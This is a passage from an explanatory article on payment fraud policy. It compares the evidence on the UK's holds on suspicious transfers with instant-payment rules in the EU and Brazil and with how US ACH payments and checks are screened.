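These are rough assumptions, but they show why banks can afford to have people handle suspicious transfers. Alerts are rare, and the average loss per scam is about £2,000. Preventing a scam also saves the bank money, because British banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim since October 7, 2024. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

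#### What happened to fraud

The government expected the holds to bring a modest net benefit, with a best estimate of £115.5 million over ten years, or about £12 million a year.

The main evidence on what happened comes from an evaluation that the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned from a consultancy. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of transfer scams fell by about 21 percent after October 2024, compared with 2023. UK Finance's figures point the other way:

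| Measure of transfer scams | Change | How the source dates each case |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value over Faster Payments, October 2024 to June 2025 compared with April to December 2023 (Frontier Economics) | Down 21% | When the victim paid |
| Number of scam payments, same periods (Frontier Economics) | Down 12% | When the victim paid |
| 2025 compared with 2024 (UK Finance) | Up 19% | When the bank closed the claim |

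UK Finance attributes the discrepancy to a difference in how cases are dated. A victim of an investment scam may take many months to realize they were scammed, so the claims that banks closed in 2025 include scams from before the new rules.

More recent figures are harder to explain this way. Losses from transfer scams reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). By then the rules had been in force for more than a year.

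Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the holds. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a presentation of the results, lists the law on delays as outside the evaluation's scope. The refund requirement began 23 days before the longer holds, so their effects overlap. The evaluation treats refunds as a key cause of the fall in fraud, because fraud fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand.

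The estimate of value also includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it may miss many of the slow investment and romance scams for which the government introduced the longer holds.

The types of scam that declined are weak evidence that intervention helps. UK Finance says losses from impersonation scams and false invoices fell to record lows in 2025. A phone call can expose these scams quickly, because the real company or bank can confirm that it did not ask for the money. But UK Finance credits investment in fraud prevention and customer education generally, not the holds.

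#### What happened to honest payers

British banks now ask more questions and delay more payments, but the number of genuine transfers they hold up is unknown. Frontier Economics reports that firms did not provide comparable data on how many payments they held, how many of those were genuine, or how long transfers took. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

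The available signs suggest the harm has not been widespread. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, and the Financial Ombudsman Service received relatively few complaints about delays. But these measures could easily miss serious harm to a small number of people. A business that cannot pay its staff may complain to its bank but not to the ombudsman, and a delayed house purchase can affect several families.

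Banks may already hold better data, because the FCA expects them to record how long each delay lasted and whether they finally completed or refused the transfer. Publishing totals from these records would show how often people released the money after looking into a case, although a completed transfer could still be a scam that the bank failed to recognize.

#### The EU and Brazil

The EU's 2024 regulation on instant payments requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such transfers. The regulation contains no equivalent of the UK's four-day hold.

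The regulation moves some checks outside the ten seconds. Before the customer authorizes the transfer, the bank checks whether the recipient's name matches the account. Banks also compare their customers with EU sanctions lists at least once a day, so they do not have to check each instant transfer against the lists. Customers can set their own limits on instant transfers. As with card payments, people can set rules and prepare information beforehand, but software has to decide on each transfer.

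Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, gives banks time to investigate suspicious transfers. When the central bank launched it in 2020, the rules let the sender's bank hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or an hour at night. Since November 2021, the recipient's bank has also been able to block suspicious money in an individual's account for up to 72 hours after it arrives, but must tell the recipient immediately.

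Suppose a criminal persuades someone to send 2,000 reais for a phone that does not exist. The transfer arrives in seconds, but the bank stops the criminal from moving the money while staff investigate. If the bank makes a mistake, an honest seller who has already handed over a phone cannot use the money for up to three days. Card networks could in principle also approve a payment immediately and delay the merchant's money, but this would not stop a thief from leaving a shop with the goods.

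### Slow payments that people do not check one by one

Older payment systems give banks hours to handle each payment. In the United States, the Automated Clearing House (ACH) carries most wages and many bill payments. It collects payments into batches and usually settles them the same day or the next business day. In 2024 it carried 33.6 billion payments worth $86.2 trillion, an average of about $2,600 each.

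Banks use software to check the files for these payments, compare totals with preset limits and post the money to accounts, and staff look into only the exceptions. Nacha, which sets the rules for ACH, introduced broader fraud monitoring requirements in 2026. These call for monitoring according to risk and do not require an individual check of every payment.

Paper checks are a closer comparison, because bank clerks once compared signatures by hand. An American bank generally has until midnight on the next banking day to return a bad check drawn on one of its accounts. Even so, under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state laws on checks, a bank that processes checks by machine need not look at each one, as long as it follows its own procedures and these do not differ unreasonably from general banking practice.

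Many businesses use a service called positive pay to choose which checks a person should see:

1. The business sends its bank a list of the checks it has written, with their numbers and amounts.
2. The bank's software compares each incoming check with the list.
3. If a check for $80 arrives altered to $8,000, the software flags it and shows an image of it to the business.
4. An employee of the business decides whether the bank should pay or return it, usually within a few hours.

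This is close to the third thought experiment, with software handling the matches and a person deciding the exceptions. That person usually works for the customer, which knows whether it wrote the check. Checks and ACH payments differ from card purchases in other ways, such as how easily a bank can return them, so they cannot show exactly what card issuers would do with an extra day. But banks no longer have clerks look at every check, even though they have more time, so lack of time is not the only thing keeping people from reviewing every payment.
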